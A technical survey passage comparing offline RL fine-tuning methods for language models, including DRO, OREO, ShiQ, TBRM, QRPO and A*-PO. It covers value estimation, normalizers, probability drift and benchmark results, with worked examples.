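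Cao and colleagues connect a deliberately low baseline to *pessimism*, the practice in offline reinforcement learning of assuming the worst about whatever the data do not cover. They show that, under certain conditions, the added imitation is equivalent to a game. An opponent picks a reward function that roughly fits the log but makes the policy look as bad as possible compared with μ, and the policy is then optimized against that choice. A policy that relies on unrated responses does badly in this game because the opponent can give those responses low rewards without contradicting the data.

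The shift in their theorem is (m − 1)/(2m·√n) for n prompts with m responses each, which is only 0.0025 for 10,000 prompts with two responses each. A value network's own errors are likely to be far larger, so lowering its output by this amount would not make them harmless.

### A value network that memorizes

So far V has been wrong by a fixed amount. When each prompt occurs once, there is a more basic problem, because the loss may not determine V at all. Zhang warns that an overly flexible predictor can memorize the residual of each prompt. If the value network can tell every prompt apart, it can set

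V(x) = r(x,y) − τ·log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

for the one response y that the log contains. The loss is then zero for any policy whatever, including the untrained reference and a model that writes nonsense.

Whether this happens depends on which network removes the residual first. Suppose V starts at the correct value, 0.62, and each update on a thumbs-up record changes V(x) four times as much as it changes τ·log-ratio. The initial residual is 0.38, of which the value network absorbs 0.30 and the policy 0.08. At τ = 1, the approved response then becomes 1.08 times as likely as under the reference, instead of 1.46 times. The policy's update on a thumbs-down is reduced in the same way. The model ends up too close to the reference, although its training loss is very low.

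This limits the earlier advice that the value should learn at least as fast as the policy. A fast value network helps when its updates carry over to other prompts, but it erases the training signal when they affect only the current prompt. The DRO experiments could not show this clearly because their prompts recurred, and a single value per prompt cannot eliminate several conflicting residuals.

Memorization also invalidates the formula for the gradient error, which treats ε(x) as independent of the response. A memorized error is positive for thumbs-up records and negative for thumbs-down ones, so it no longer cancels even for on-policy data. Blocking gradients between the two networks does not help, because the value has still learned from the same rating. Zhang's safeguard for a separately trained predictor is to fit it on different records from the ones it is applied to, for example by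 splitting the log into parts and predicting each part with a network trained on the rest.

### Unseen text can absorb the missing probability

Suppose the value network does not memorize. A single record still says very little about V, because of how small the probabilities of texts are. If a model gives each token of a response a probability of 0.5 on average, a response of 100 tokens has a probability of about 10^−30. For the residual to be zero, the policy must give this response the probability

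10^−30·exp( (r − V)/τ )

The only requirement is that this number stay below 1. Taking logarithms, and using 30·log 10 ≈ 69, gives

V ≥ r − 69τ

and no upper limit. At τ = 1, a thumbs-up is consistent with any value from −68 upward. As before, the probabilities of unseen text can adjust to compensate.

Logging more responses to the same prompt barely changes this. Zhang shows that when the value is free to vary, the logged responses fix only the ratios between their probabilities, so leaving out even one possible response can make the solution ambiguous. A known V* would fix the probability of each logged response and the total left for unseen responses, but not how the policy should divide that total if there are two or more of them.

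Sparse coverage also changes the effect of an error in V. The table uses the earlier example, with ratings of 1 and 0, τ = 1 and V* = 0.62. It gives the factor by which training multiplies each response's reference probability, first when the two responses are the only ones possible, and then when both are rare among many others.

| Fixed V | Good, only two possible | Good, rare text | Bad, only two possible | Bad, rare text |
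|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.31 | 2.72 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.62 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

A low value makes the good response less likely than it should be when only two responses are possible, but more likely than it should be when the responses are rare texts, because nothing in the log counteracts the increase. In the second case the full error reaches the policy, multiplying the probability of every logged response to the prompt by exp(−ε/τ). The ratio between the good and bad responses is still correct, at 2.72, but both probabilities are wrong.

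Faye and colleagues cite such value errors as a reason to drop the value network. They argue that the errors bias DRO when the data differ from the policy, and that training two coupled networks is unstable. Their method, reward partitioning optimization (RPO), replaces V with

τ·log Σ π_ref(y|x)·exp( r(x,y)/τ )

where the sum covers only the logged responses to the prompt. This is the lowest value that still allows zero loss, because it leaves no probability for any other text. With one logged response, it equals r + τ·log π_ref(y|x), and the training target becomes a probability of 1 for that response. The rating cancels, so RPO would train the model to repeat a thumbs-down response as firmly as a thumbs-up one. Faye and colleagues tested RPO on UltraFeedback, where each prompt has several responses and the ratings at least affect how the method divides the probability among them.

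Where the unseen probability goes matters for users, and the results can be bad with pair methods because they leave the level of the probabilities free. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) documents cases in which DPO's loss falls steadily while the preferred response becomes less likely. The probability can move to responses with the opposite meaning, even in training on a single prompt with one-token responses. A correct V(x) would keep the target for an approved response from falling below its reference probability, because V* never exceeds the best possible rating. For 0/1 ratings, a developer can enforce part of this by restricting the network's output to the range from 0 to 1, which keeps the target at or above the reference probability for a thumbs-up and at or below it for a thumbs-down.

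Regularization can also give some direct control over unseen responses without ratings. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) splits DPO's loss into a part that uses the feedback and a regularizer that does not, and notes that the regularizer can therefore apply to additional, unlabelled responses. This can keep unseen text from drifting, but it can't identify V. Multiplying a probability of 10^−30 by 2.72 instead of 1.46 takes too little probability from other text to noticeably change any regularizer's value.

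### What the other prompts have to supply

Since a prompt's own record cannot determine V, the network must learn from ratings on similar prompts to predict, from the prompt alone, how good the reference's responses usually are. The precision it needs depends on τ. For rare texts, an error of τ·log 2 in V makes every logged response to the prompt half or twice as likely as it should be. At τ = 1 this error is 0.69, more than half of the range between 0 and 1, so even a crude prediction may be good enough. At τ = 0.1 it is 0.07. DRO's main experiments used τ = 1, which may be one reason that giving a whole batch the same value lost only 4.5 points.

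At small τ, V* is close to 1 − τ·log(1/p), where p is the prompt's approval rate, so an error in the learned value can be expressed as an error in p. If the network's prediction corresponds to an approval rate of p̂, the policy gives the logged responses p/p̂ times their correct probability. For example, predicting 10% when the true rate is 5% halves their probability. Estimating such a rate takes many similar prompts. With 100 prompts and a true rate of 5%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, nearly half the rate itself.

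The learned value is also reliable only if similar prompts are similar in difficulty. If the network cannot distinguish the earlier easy prompt from the hard one, it will predict the same value for both and fail just as a shared baseline does. A more powerful network could separate them, but it could also memorize the training data more easily. Only a test on prompts outside the training data can show which it has done.

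Poor coverage adds a separate cost, which remains even if the baseline is good. Cao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy's score can fall short of the optimum when the baseline is the average over several responses to the same prompt. For n prompts, the shortfall is at most proportional to

√( (1 + C)/n )

where C measures how poorly the log covers the responses of the worst-covered policy under consideration. It is built from the average of π/μ over a policy's own responses. If this ratio averages 1.1 per token, independently across tokens, it averages about 13,800 over 100 tokens, and keeping the same bound takes roughly that many times more prompts.

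With the slightly lowered baseline, the trained policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy whose responses the log covers, however poorly the log covers other policies. Covering one good policy is a more realistic requirement for a log of user conversations, which contains mostly ordinary behaviour. But both theorems require a baseline computed from at least two responses per prompt, so neither applies to a value that a network has learned from one response per prompt.

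## Token-level versions for reasoning and dialogue, 2024 to 2025

DRO computes one residual per response, so it weights every token's update equally. This is crude for long answers, because a low rating counts against every line of a mathematics solution even if the first ten lines are correct and the error is in the eleventh. From late 2024, several methods returned to the token-level approach of path consistency learning, which assigns a value to each partial response.

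### From one normalizer to a chain of values

Write s_t for the prompt followed by the first t tokens of the response, so that s_0 is the prompt x. The log-partition value of a partial response has the same form as before, except that the average now covers the ways in which the reference policy could finish it:

V*(s_t) = τ·log E_ref[ exp(r/τ) | s_t ]

At s_0 this is V*(x), and for a complete response it is the rating r. The optimality equation for a single token a is

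τ·log( π*(a|s_t)/π_ref(a|s_t) ) = V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

The optimal policy therefore makes a token more likely if the token raises the value and less likely if the token lowers it. Summing these equations over a whole response gives DRO's equation, with r − V*(x) on the right.

Suppose the first step of a solution is equally likely to be good or bad under the reference. The reference reaches the right answer 90% of the time after a good step and 10% of the time after a bad one. At τ = 1, the value is 0.62 before the step, 0.93 after a good step and 0.16 after a bad one. The table gives τ times the log-ratio that each part of the solution should have.

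| Solution | First step | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good step, right answer | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Good step, wrong answer | 0.31 | −0.93 | −0.62 |
| Bad step, right answer | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Bad step, wrong answer | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.62 |

The whole-response equation contains only the totals. These would be enough if every possible solution had a rating, because the probabilities of all whole responses determine the probability of every token. They are not enough when only a few solutions have ratings, and the policy may then learn to avoid a good first step because it appeared in a failed solution.

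This problem is worse in mathematics than in conversation. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly the updates from good and bad responses oppose each other. The conflict was much stronger on MATH, a set of competition problems, than on film reviews or Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, because right and wrong solutions share many of their tokens. Training a model to raise the probability of correct solutions and lower that of incorrect ones made both probabilities fall. The paper's basic update has no penalty on the log-ratio. DRO has one, so it should suffer less, but the solutions still share just as many tokens.

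Direct Q-function optimization (DQO; Ji and colleagues, October 2024) fits the one-token equation with a policy and a value network. It becomes DRO if the whole response counts as one action. Each token's target in the one-token equation depends on the value network's prediction for the next position. Early in training these predictions are poor, and only the last token's equation contains the rating. DQO therefore uses a weighted average of equations that span one token, two tokens and so on to the end of the response.

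### OREO

Offline reasoning optimization (OREO, December 2024) uses only the equations that run to the end. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, define a residual for each position, which for a single final rating is

δ_t = r − V(s_t) − τ·(log-ratio of all tokens after s_t)

The value network minimizes the average of δ_t² over the positions. The policy minimizes the same squares, but the gradient of each δ_t² passes only through the next token. Without this restriction, later tokens would receive larger updates because they appear in more of the residuals. With it, each token's update is proportional to its own δ_t, whereas in DRO every token's update is proportional to δ_0.

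In the example, suppose the values are correct and the policy still equals the reference. OREO and DRO then give the first step the same push, r − 0.62, so a good step in a failed solution still becomes less likely. Averaged over many solutions, the push on a good first step is +0.28. The methods differ on the steps that follow. After a good first step, a right answer gets a push of 0.07 from OREO and 0.38 from DRO, while a wrong answer gets −0.93 from OREO and −0.62 from DRO. OREO's value network therefore acts as a separate baseline for every position. The one-token equation would credit the good step immediately, even in a failed solution, but only if the network already predicted 0.93 after it.

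The policy loss also contains a KL penalty toward the reference at each logged position, with weight α = 0.01. This penalty covers every possible next token, so it restrains some text that is not in the log. It also moves the minimum away from the tilted optimum. The weight of 0.01 is not negligible, because the squared residual multiplies a token's own squared log-ratio by τ², which is 0.0009 at OREO's τ of 0.03.

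#### Experiments

Wang and colleagues tested OREO on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they sampled 10 solutions to each training problem rather than one. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they sampled 16 and kept at most four correct and four incorrect ones. A program checked the answers, and a correct one earned a reward of 1. The value network's learning rate was 20 times the policy's, in line with the Trust-PCL advice.

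| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B | MATH, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B | MATH, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.5% | 47.5% | 82.9% | 46.8% |
| Imitating correct solutions | 74.9% | 50.3% | 83.6% | 47.2% |
| DPO | 74.4% | 49.2% | 82.4% | 47.2% |
| KTO | 73.4% | 48.3% | 82.5% | 46.9% |
| OREO | 77.3% | 52.5% | 85.9% | 49.2% |

OREO beats imitation, the best baseline overall, by 2.0 to 2.4 points in every column. The comparison with KTO is less informative because KTO may have barely trained. Its learning rate on the smaller model was a hundredth of OREO's, and its scores are very close to the starting model's.

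In ALFWorld, OREO completed 79.1% of 134 tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 69.4% for DPO and 68.7% for imitation. In familiar rooms, OREO completed 80.7% of 140 tasks and imitation completed 79.3%, a difference of two tasks.

The experiments do not include DRO, but response-level OREO is close to it. This variant trains the policy only on δ_0, which is DRO's residual, and keeps the KL penalty. It did worse than token-level OREO on the mathematics tasks, even though Wang and colleagues tuned its α separately. A third version, which treats each line or sentence of reasoning as one action, matched the token version and was slightly better on GSM8K, possibly because the value network's predictions are noisy at individual tokens. Wang and colleagues also reimplemented DQO, whose code was not public, and measured 75.1% on GSM8K and 49.4% on MATH with the smaller model.

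#### Using the value to guide search

After training, the value network can help choose between partial solutions. The search keeps B partial solutions, generates B possible next steps for each, and retains the B results with the highest values. With B = 7, this raised accuracy over greedy decoding by a relative 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, though greedy decoding writes only one solution while the search generates 49 candidate steps at a time. In ALFWorld, the agent cannot foresee how the environment will respond, so it samples several actions and takes the one with the highest value. Sampling five actions gave most of the benefit.

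The values that proved useful here look more like ordinary success rates than log-partition values. The best-fit value is the ordinary success rate while the policy remains close to the reference. In one published example, a false arithmetic step lowers the prediction from 0.816 to 0.385. If these numbers were V* at τ = 0.03, the reference's chance of success would be 0.2% before the mistake and about one in a billion after it. The exact V* would be a poor guide at this τ, because it is 0.997 for a 90% chance of success and 0.93 for a 10% chance.

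Token-level values also allow a consistency check, since the change in value over a step should equal τ times the step's log-ratio. Wang and colleagues compared the two and found that the log-ratios were generally much smaller. On a harder problem, the value network identified the correct next step but the log-ratios did not. They suggest that the policy is less expressive because it computes the probabilities of all next tokens from a single internal state, while the value network can process the text with the new step included. The small τ could also explain the gap, since the policy would have to make the false step 1.7 million times less likely to match a fall in value of 0.431.

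### ShiQ: a value stored in the logits

A second network roughly doubles the memory that training needs. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, avoid it by reading the values from the policy's own logits, as Guo and colleagues had done in 2021. Richemond, who led the DRO work, is one of the authors. At each position, let v(s) be the log-sum-exp of the logits. ShiQ, short for shifted Q, changes the earlier approach in three ways:

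1. **The reference moves into the logits.** In soft Q-learning with a KL penalty, the policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(Q/τ), so generating text would require both models. ShiQ redefines the logits to include log π_ref and the division by τ, and an ordinary softmax then gives the policy.
2. **The reference's log-sum-exp becomes the zero point.** If all rewards were zero, the reference would already be optimal and training should leave it alone. With raw logits the loss would not be zero, because pretraining leaves v at a different level at each position. ShiQ uses the difference v(s) − v_ref(s), which is zero everywhere at the start.
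3. **Every equation runs to the end of the response.** The one-token equation carries the final reward back by about one token per update, so a 500-token response would need some 500 updates before the reward affected its first token.

For a single final reward, the loss is the average over the data of

Σ_t [ r − τ·( v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t) ) − τ·(log-ratio of all tokens after s_t) ]²

This is the sum of OREO's squared residuals with V(s_t) = τ·(v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t)). Training needs one scored response per prompt, from any source. Clavier and colleagues prove that minimizing this sum gives the optimal policy if the data cover everything the reference model can produce.

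A log-sum-exp over one vocabulary can equal V*(x), which involves a sum over all responses, because the level of the logits at each position is free and training can set it to make the two match. V* is then easy to read from the logits, but ShiQ still has to learn V, and a single record per prompt leaves it as undetermined as it is in DRO. Because the values start at zero, thumbs-down ratings coded as 0 have no effect at first, as in DRO with V = 0.

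#### Experiments with ShiQ

In a small problem with three actions and unrepresentative logged data, ShiQ converged to the tilted optimum. Contrastive policy gradient (CoPG), which fits the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, also converged to it. In a grid world with an intermediate reward of 4 and a final reward of 3, only ShiQ consistently collected both rewards, because the other methods used only each path's total reward.

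For language, Clavier and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and on UltraFeedback. A reward model scored the trained model's answers to 128 validation prompts. ShiQ roughly matched CoPG, although CoPG needs two responses per prompt. On the Anthropic dialogues, ShiQ reached higher rewards than DPO and a baseline labelled DRO. That baseline had no value network and used the variance loss, which cannot be estimated within a prompt from one response, so the result is not evidence against DRO-V.

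ShiQ also beat multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG on BFCL-V3, a test of whether models call software functions correctly over several turns, where each turn has its own reward. The comparison is imprecise because the dataset had only 200 examples, 40 of them used for testing.

The ablations are more informative. One of them keeps only the equation for the whole response:

[ r − τ·( v(x) − v_ref(x) ) − τ·log-ratio ]²

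This is DRO's loss with the value network replaced by a number read from the logits. It matched full ShiQ on the dialogues, and also on BFCL-V3 when it could use the reward for each turn. The token-level equations brought no measurable benefit in these comparisons, whereas OREO's did on mathematics. The two findings are compatible if token-level credit matters mainly where good and bad responses share most of their text, as Oh and colleagues' measurements suggest. ShiQ did worse without the second change, the new zero point, and the version with one-token equations failed to propagate the reward.

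### Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, use one residual for the whole response and read the value directly from the logits. Apart from a constant factor, the loss of their method (TBRM) is

[ r − τ·v(x) − τ·log-ratio ]²

This is the whole-response version of ShiQ without the subtraction of v_ref. Omitting the subtraction probably matters little here because τ is only 0.002. If pretraining leaves v(x) at 20, the implied value is 0.04, which is small next to a reward of 1. At τ = 0.1, the implied value would be 2, larger than any reward. The small τ creates a different difficulty, because v(x) must reach 500 to give a value of 1.

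The experiments used two Qwen2.5-Math models and about 17,400 competition problems with integer answers. At each step the current model wrote new solutions to 128 problems, and a program checked them. This table averages the accuracies that Yuan and colleagues report on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Solutions per problem | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.8% | 25.8% |
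| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

TBRM leads the comparable method by about one point in each case, though not on every benchmark. With one solution per problem and no critic, the 7-billion-parameter run used a third less memory than PPO. Each step was 1.3 times as fast as PPO's and 3.1 times as fast as that of GRPO with four solutions per problem.

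Yuan and colleagues describe TBRM as fully off-policy and prove that it converges when trained on data from any policy, with a bound that depends on how well the data cover the responses of other policies. The bound uses the ratio of how often two policies visit each state, rather than the product of their probability ratios for successive tokens. This is a large improvement when many paths lead to the same state, but in text each state is the entire preceding text, which only one path can reach. The visit ratio for a complete response therefore equals the product of the token ratios, and the bound can still grow exponentially with length.

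The experiments do not test off-policy learning either, because every update used solutions the current model had just written. On such data, an error in v(x) does not bias the policy's part of the update, so TBRM could improve the policy even if v(x) remained far from 500.

The paper compares its loss with DRO's but includes no experiment against DRO. Its summary table lists DRO's family of methods as needing several responses per prompt. This is wrong for DRO-V, and a footnote acknowledges that a separate model can estimate the value.

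### More values, more errors

DRO uses one value for a 500-token response, while OREO and ShiQ use 500. If the policy fits the token equations exactly, an error of ε in one intermediate value multiplies the probability of the token before it by exp(ε/τ) and divides the probability of the token after it by the same factor. At τ = 0.03, an error of 0.05 changes both by a factor of 5.3. The two changes cancel in the probability of the logged response, so a whole-response score would not reveal them. They still matter because the model generates text one token at a time and may now choose a wrong token.

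There is also little data for learning these values. Ten solutions to a problem share the prompt but soon diverge, and after that each partial solution has only one known outcome. The network must then either estimate its value from similar partial solutions to other problems or memorize the outcome. Treating whole reasoning steps as actions reduces the number of values to learn, which is consistent with the good results of step-level OREO. However, finer feedback still leaves some overlap between right and wrong text. In Oh and colleagues' experiments with preferences between individual steps, reducing the weight of harmful updates still raised average accuracy from 44.8% to 47.3%.

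### Does sharing a network hurt?

Richemond and colleagues found that DRO did much worse when the policy and the value shared a network, yet ShiQ and TBRM use a single network for both and work well. Clavier and colleagues cite the DRO result as a reason to prefer their method, since it needs no second network, but they do not explain why sharing should work in their case.

The zero point is probably part of the answer. DRO's shared network used policy logits as value outputs, at τ = 1. If those outputs started at the arbitrary level left by pretraining, that level would have outweighed the ratings, which had a standard deviation of 1, in the first residuals. Correcting it would have required large changes to the same weights that produce the text. ShiQ removes this problem by subtraction, and it performed worse without that step. TBRM's tiny τ makes the level almost irrelevant, and its fresh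 data make errors in the value less harmful.

DRO's test also used a smaller model and a language model as judge, while the later methods used models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and measured reward or accuracy. Neither Clavier and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues trained a version of their method with a separate value network, so their results show that shared values can work but not whether they work as well as separate ones. OREO's value network recognized wrong steps better than its policy did, which is some evidence for keeping the two separate. Settling the question would require running DRO-V and whole-response ShiQ with the same model, log and τ, and one response per prompt.

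## Computing the normalizer instead of learning it, 2025

DRO, OREO and ShiQ all learn the value, either in a separate network or in the policy's own logits. Other methods from 2025 onward compute it from several rated responses to the same prompt. This avoids the errors of a value network, but user logs rarely contain more than one rated response per prompt.

### How many samples the normalizer needs

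Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, but a text's wording has no effect on the sum beyond its probability and its rating. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, therefore group the texts by rating:

Z(x) = Σ_r P_ref(r|x)·exp(r/τ)

Here P_ref(r|x) is the probability that a response from the reference policy earns the rating r. Anyone who knows this distribution can compute Z exactly. Otherwise one can estimate Z by drawing N responses from the reference policy, rating them, and averaging exp(r/τ). The number of draws needed depends on how often the reference policy produces exceptionally good responses, because the exponential gives them most of the weight.

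Matrenok and colleagues work out the case of normally distributed ratings with standard deviation σ. For large N, the estimate of log Z has a standard deviation of

√( (exp(σ²/τ²) − 1)/N )

With σ = 1 and τ = 0.1, bringing this down to 1 takes e^100 draws per prompt. The paper gives this as about 10^40, but e^100 is 2.7 × 10^43, about 2,700 times larger. A rougher criterion gives roughly 10^23 draws, which is still far too many to be practical. At τ = 0.1, most of the average comes from ratings about 10 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal distribution produces one of those about once in that many draws.

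The estimate can be far too low when the sample is small. For normal ratings, V* is the mean plus σ²/(2τ), which here is 5 standard deviations above the mean. The estimate can never exceed the best rating drawn, and the best of eight draws is typically only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The estimate is therefore typically at least 3.6 standard deviations too low. For rare texts, this error makes the target probability of each logged response e^36 times too high.

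Ratings of 0 and 1 are far easier, because the response that dominates the average is an ordinary approved one. If users approve a share p of the reference's responses and τ is small, the standard deviation of the estimated log Z is roughly

√( (1 − p)/(p·N) )

At p = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, it reaches 1 with 19 draws instead of e^100. Nineteen draws are still too few for a reliable estimate, because in 38% of cases they contain no approved response, and the estimated value is then 0 instead of 0.70. With 59 draws, the chance of at least one approved response is 95%.

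### QRPO: a reward with a known normalizer

Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, changes the reward until its distribution is known. It replaces the rating of a response with its quantile q(x,y), the share of the reference's responses to the same prompt that are rated no higher. If ratings are continuous, the quantiles of the reference's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, since by definition 30% of them have a quantile below 0.3, and so on. The average of exp(q/τ) is then a simple integral:

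Z_q = ∫ exp(t/τ) dt from 0 to 1 = τ·(e^(1/τ) − 1)

This number is the same for every prompt. QRPO minimizes the same squared residual as DRO, with a constant in place of the value network:

[ q(x,y) − τ·log Z_q − τ·log-ratio ]²

At τ = 0.1, Z_q is 0.1 × (22,026 − 1) ≈ 2,203. Its logarithm is 7.70, so the subtracted value is 0.1 × 7.70 = 0.77. The table shows the effect for responses of different quality.

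| Quantile of the response | Residual at the first step | Target change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.23 | 10 times as likely |
| 0.90 | 0.13 | 3.7 times |
| 0.77 | 0.00 | unchanged |
| 0.50 | −0.27 | 0.067 times |
| 0.10 | −0.67 | 0.0012 times |

At the start of training, only responses above the 77th percentile become more likely. At the optimum, the top 23% of the reference's responses hold 90% of the probability. A smaller τ raises the percentile threshold, so only the top 5% gain probability at τ = 0.01 and only the top 1% at τ = 0.001.

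A single constant works for every prompt because the quantile already removes the effect of the prompt's difficulty. A response to an easy prompt is ranked only against other responses to that prompt, which avoids the problem that a shared baseline causes in KTO and BCO. However, quantiles also discard the size of the differences between responses. If every response to a prompt is almost equally good, their quantiles still range from 0 to 1, so training treats trivial differences as large ones.

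As a partial remedy, Matrenok and colleagues let a developer apply any increasing function f to the quantile, as long as the normalizer stays finite. The normalizer is then the integral of exp(f(t)/τ). For example, the inverse of the normal distribution function turns the quantiles into normally distributed rewards, with Z = exp(1/(2τ²)). Choosing f = log gives exactly the policy that draws N = 1/τ + 1 responses from the reference (11 at τ = 0.1) and keeps the best. In preliminary tests, the logarithm did slightly worse than the plain quantile. Each function gives every prompt the same reward distribution, so none of them restores the differences between prompts that the ranking removed.

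#### Estimating the quantile

QRPO computes the normalizer exactly but has to estimate the quantile q. It draws n responses from the reference, scores them, and takes the fraction that score no higher than the training response. The standard deviation of this estimate is √(q(1 − q)/n), or 0.16 for a response near the median with n = 10. Dividing by τ = 0.1 gives an error of 1.6 in the target log-ratio, which is a factor of about 5 in probability. This is still much smaller than the error of 36 or more from estimating Z with eight normally distributed ratings. The quantile estimate is also right on average, whereas the logarithm of a sampled average is too low on average.

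With n = 1, the estimated quantile used as the reward is 1 if the training response scores at least as high as the single reference response, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over possible reference responses, this estimate equals the correct quantile, so the noise slows learning without changing the solution, as disagreement between users does in DRO. Matrenok and colleagues used n = 1 for their main chat results on one dataset and n = 3 on the other.

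More reference responses helped when the training responses came from the reference policy. They made little difference when a stronger model had written the training responses, because most of these responses outscored nearly everything the reference policy produced, and one or three draws were enough to show that.

#### Quantiles of thumbs ratings

The formula for Z_q assumes that ties are rare, but with 0/1 ratings nearly all responses are tied. On a prompt with approval rate p, a thumbs-up response has quantile 1 and a thumbs-down response has quantile 1 − p, because all the other thumbs-down responses count as rated no higher. If the approval rate is 5%, a thumbs-down response therefore has a quantile of 0.95. Subtracting the usual 0.77 for τ = 0.1 leaves a positive value, so training makes the thumbs-down response more likely. At this τ, the same happens on every prompt with an approval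 rate below 23%.

For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues replace the formula with an estimate of how often the reference earns each value. This gives a correct normalizer for the quantile reward, about 0.953 in the example. But the quantile rewards for a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down differ by only p = 0.05, so the optimum raises the share of approved responses from 5% to just 8%, compared with 99.9% using the original ratings and the same τ. The original V* also requires only an estimate of p, so for thumbs ratings the quantile adds no benefit and weakens learning on hard prompts.

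### QRPO against the pair methods

The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, trained on two chat datasets, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. ArmoRM, a public reward model, scored the responses for all methods. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models per method, varying the data, the learning rate and τ, and selected the best on a validation set. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model.

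| Model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and divides log-probabilities by length. QRPO leads with Llama and roughly ties the best alternative with Mistral. Without the length correction, DPO and SimPO are both ahead of QRPO with Mistral on Magpie-Air.

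On LeetCode programming problems, the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. The Llama model started at an average pass rate of 20.9%. QRPO raised this to 32.7%, DPO to 30.2%, REBEL to 26.1% and SimPO to 22.3%, while imitating correct solutions lowered it to 18.8%. Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's lead to the absolute signal that is lost when pass rates are converted to preferences. That can't be the whole explanation, because REBEL fits the actual difference in reward and still did worse than DPO. The experiments also treated pass rates as continuous, although they can tie. On a problem where the reference model fails every test, each failed program has a quantile of 1.

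To measure length bias, Matrenok and colleagues compared each trained model's log-ratio for its responses with their length relative to other responses to the same prompt. DPO and SimPO had made longer responses disproportionately likely, even though SimPO's were shorter on average than DPO's. QRPO and REBEL showed much less of this pattern. Both use scores directly from ArmoRM, whose training was designed to counteract length bias, whereas DPO and SimPO are trained only on which response won. REBEL cancels the normalizer and still shows less length bias, so computing the normalizer does not explain the reduction. A weak correlation also does not imply short answers. With Llama on UltraFeedback, QRPO won 65.6% of comparisons before the length correction and 49.8% after it, which suggests that its answers were long.

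Matrenok and colleagues say they did not compare QRPO with DRO because training a policy and a value jointly loses the simplicity they were testing for, and because DRO has no open implementation. Their experiments therefore do not show whether a computed normalizer works better than a learned one.

### Do absolute targets stop probability from drifting?

Matrenok and colleagues argue that absolute targets prevent the drift toward unseen text that pairwise methods allow. Each logged response has a target probability, and once the model assigns it that probability, the residual is zero and the response no longer contributes to the gradient.

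The paper's measurements support the argument at τ = 0.1. In a dataset built for DPO, the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45, on either side of the 0.77 threshold. During training, the preferred responses became more likely than under the reference, after an initial dip, and the rejected ones became less likely. For τ between 0.0001 and 0.01, both groups became less likely, as the targets require, because the threshold is then at least 0.95.

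However, the best chat results came from τ = 0.0003. The subtracted value there is 0.9976, so a response that beats every reference draw gets a first residual of 0.0024, while one that loses to every draw gets −0.9976. Training therefore almost entirely makes poor responses less likely. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that nothing here controls which responses gain the lost probability, and that the model improves quickly at first and later deteriorates sharply. The target for a response with quantile 0 is e^−3,325 times its reference probability, so in practice training never stops pushing its probability down.

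Absolute targets therefore limit drift only when τ is large enough for training to reach them. Even then, they fix only the total probability left for unseen text, as a correct V* does in DRO. The model's generalization determines how that total is divided. Matrenok and colleagues recommend a larger τ with several rounds of training, each starting from a new reference and fresh responses. For a fixed reward, N rounds at τ have the same optimum as one round at τ/N, because each round multiplies the policy by exp(r/τ). Under QRPO the equivalence is only approximate, because a new reference changes the quantiles.

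### A*-PO: several samples first, then one at a time

Where a program can check answers, the rating is 0 or 1 and sampling V* directly is practical. Brantley and colleagues built A*-PO (policy optimization via optimal advantage regression) on this fact. It has two stages:

1. Before training, the reference policy writes N = 8 solutions to every problem. The logarithm of the average of exp(r/τ), times τ, gives an estimated value for each problem.
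2. During training, the current policy writes one new solution per problem, and gradient descent reduces the squared residual with the stored value in place of V(x).

The first stage needs no gradients and runs on fast text-generation software. The second needs neither a critic nor a group of responses, so each training step takes little compute. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the MATH dataset. Before training, the model scored 62.8% on the 500-problem test. The hours include A*-PO's first stage, and GRPO used two solutions per problem.

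| Method | MATH500 | Training hours | Peak memory | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 74.4% | 20.5 | 93% | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 73.2% | 20.2 | 78% | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 74.6% | 14.7 | 99% | 0.124 |
| A*-PO | 76.2% | 11.0 | 77% | 0.078 |

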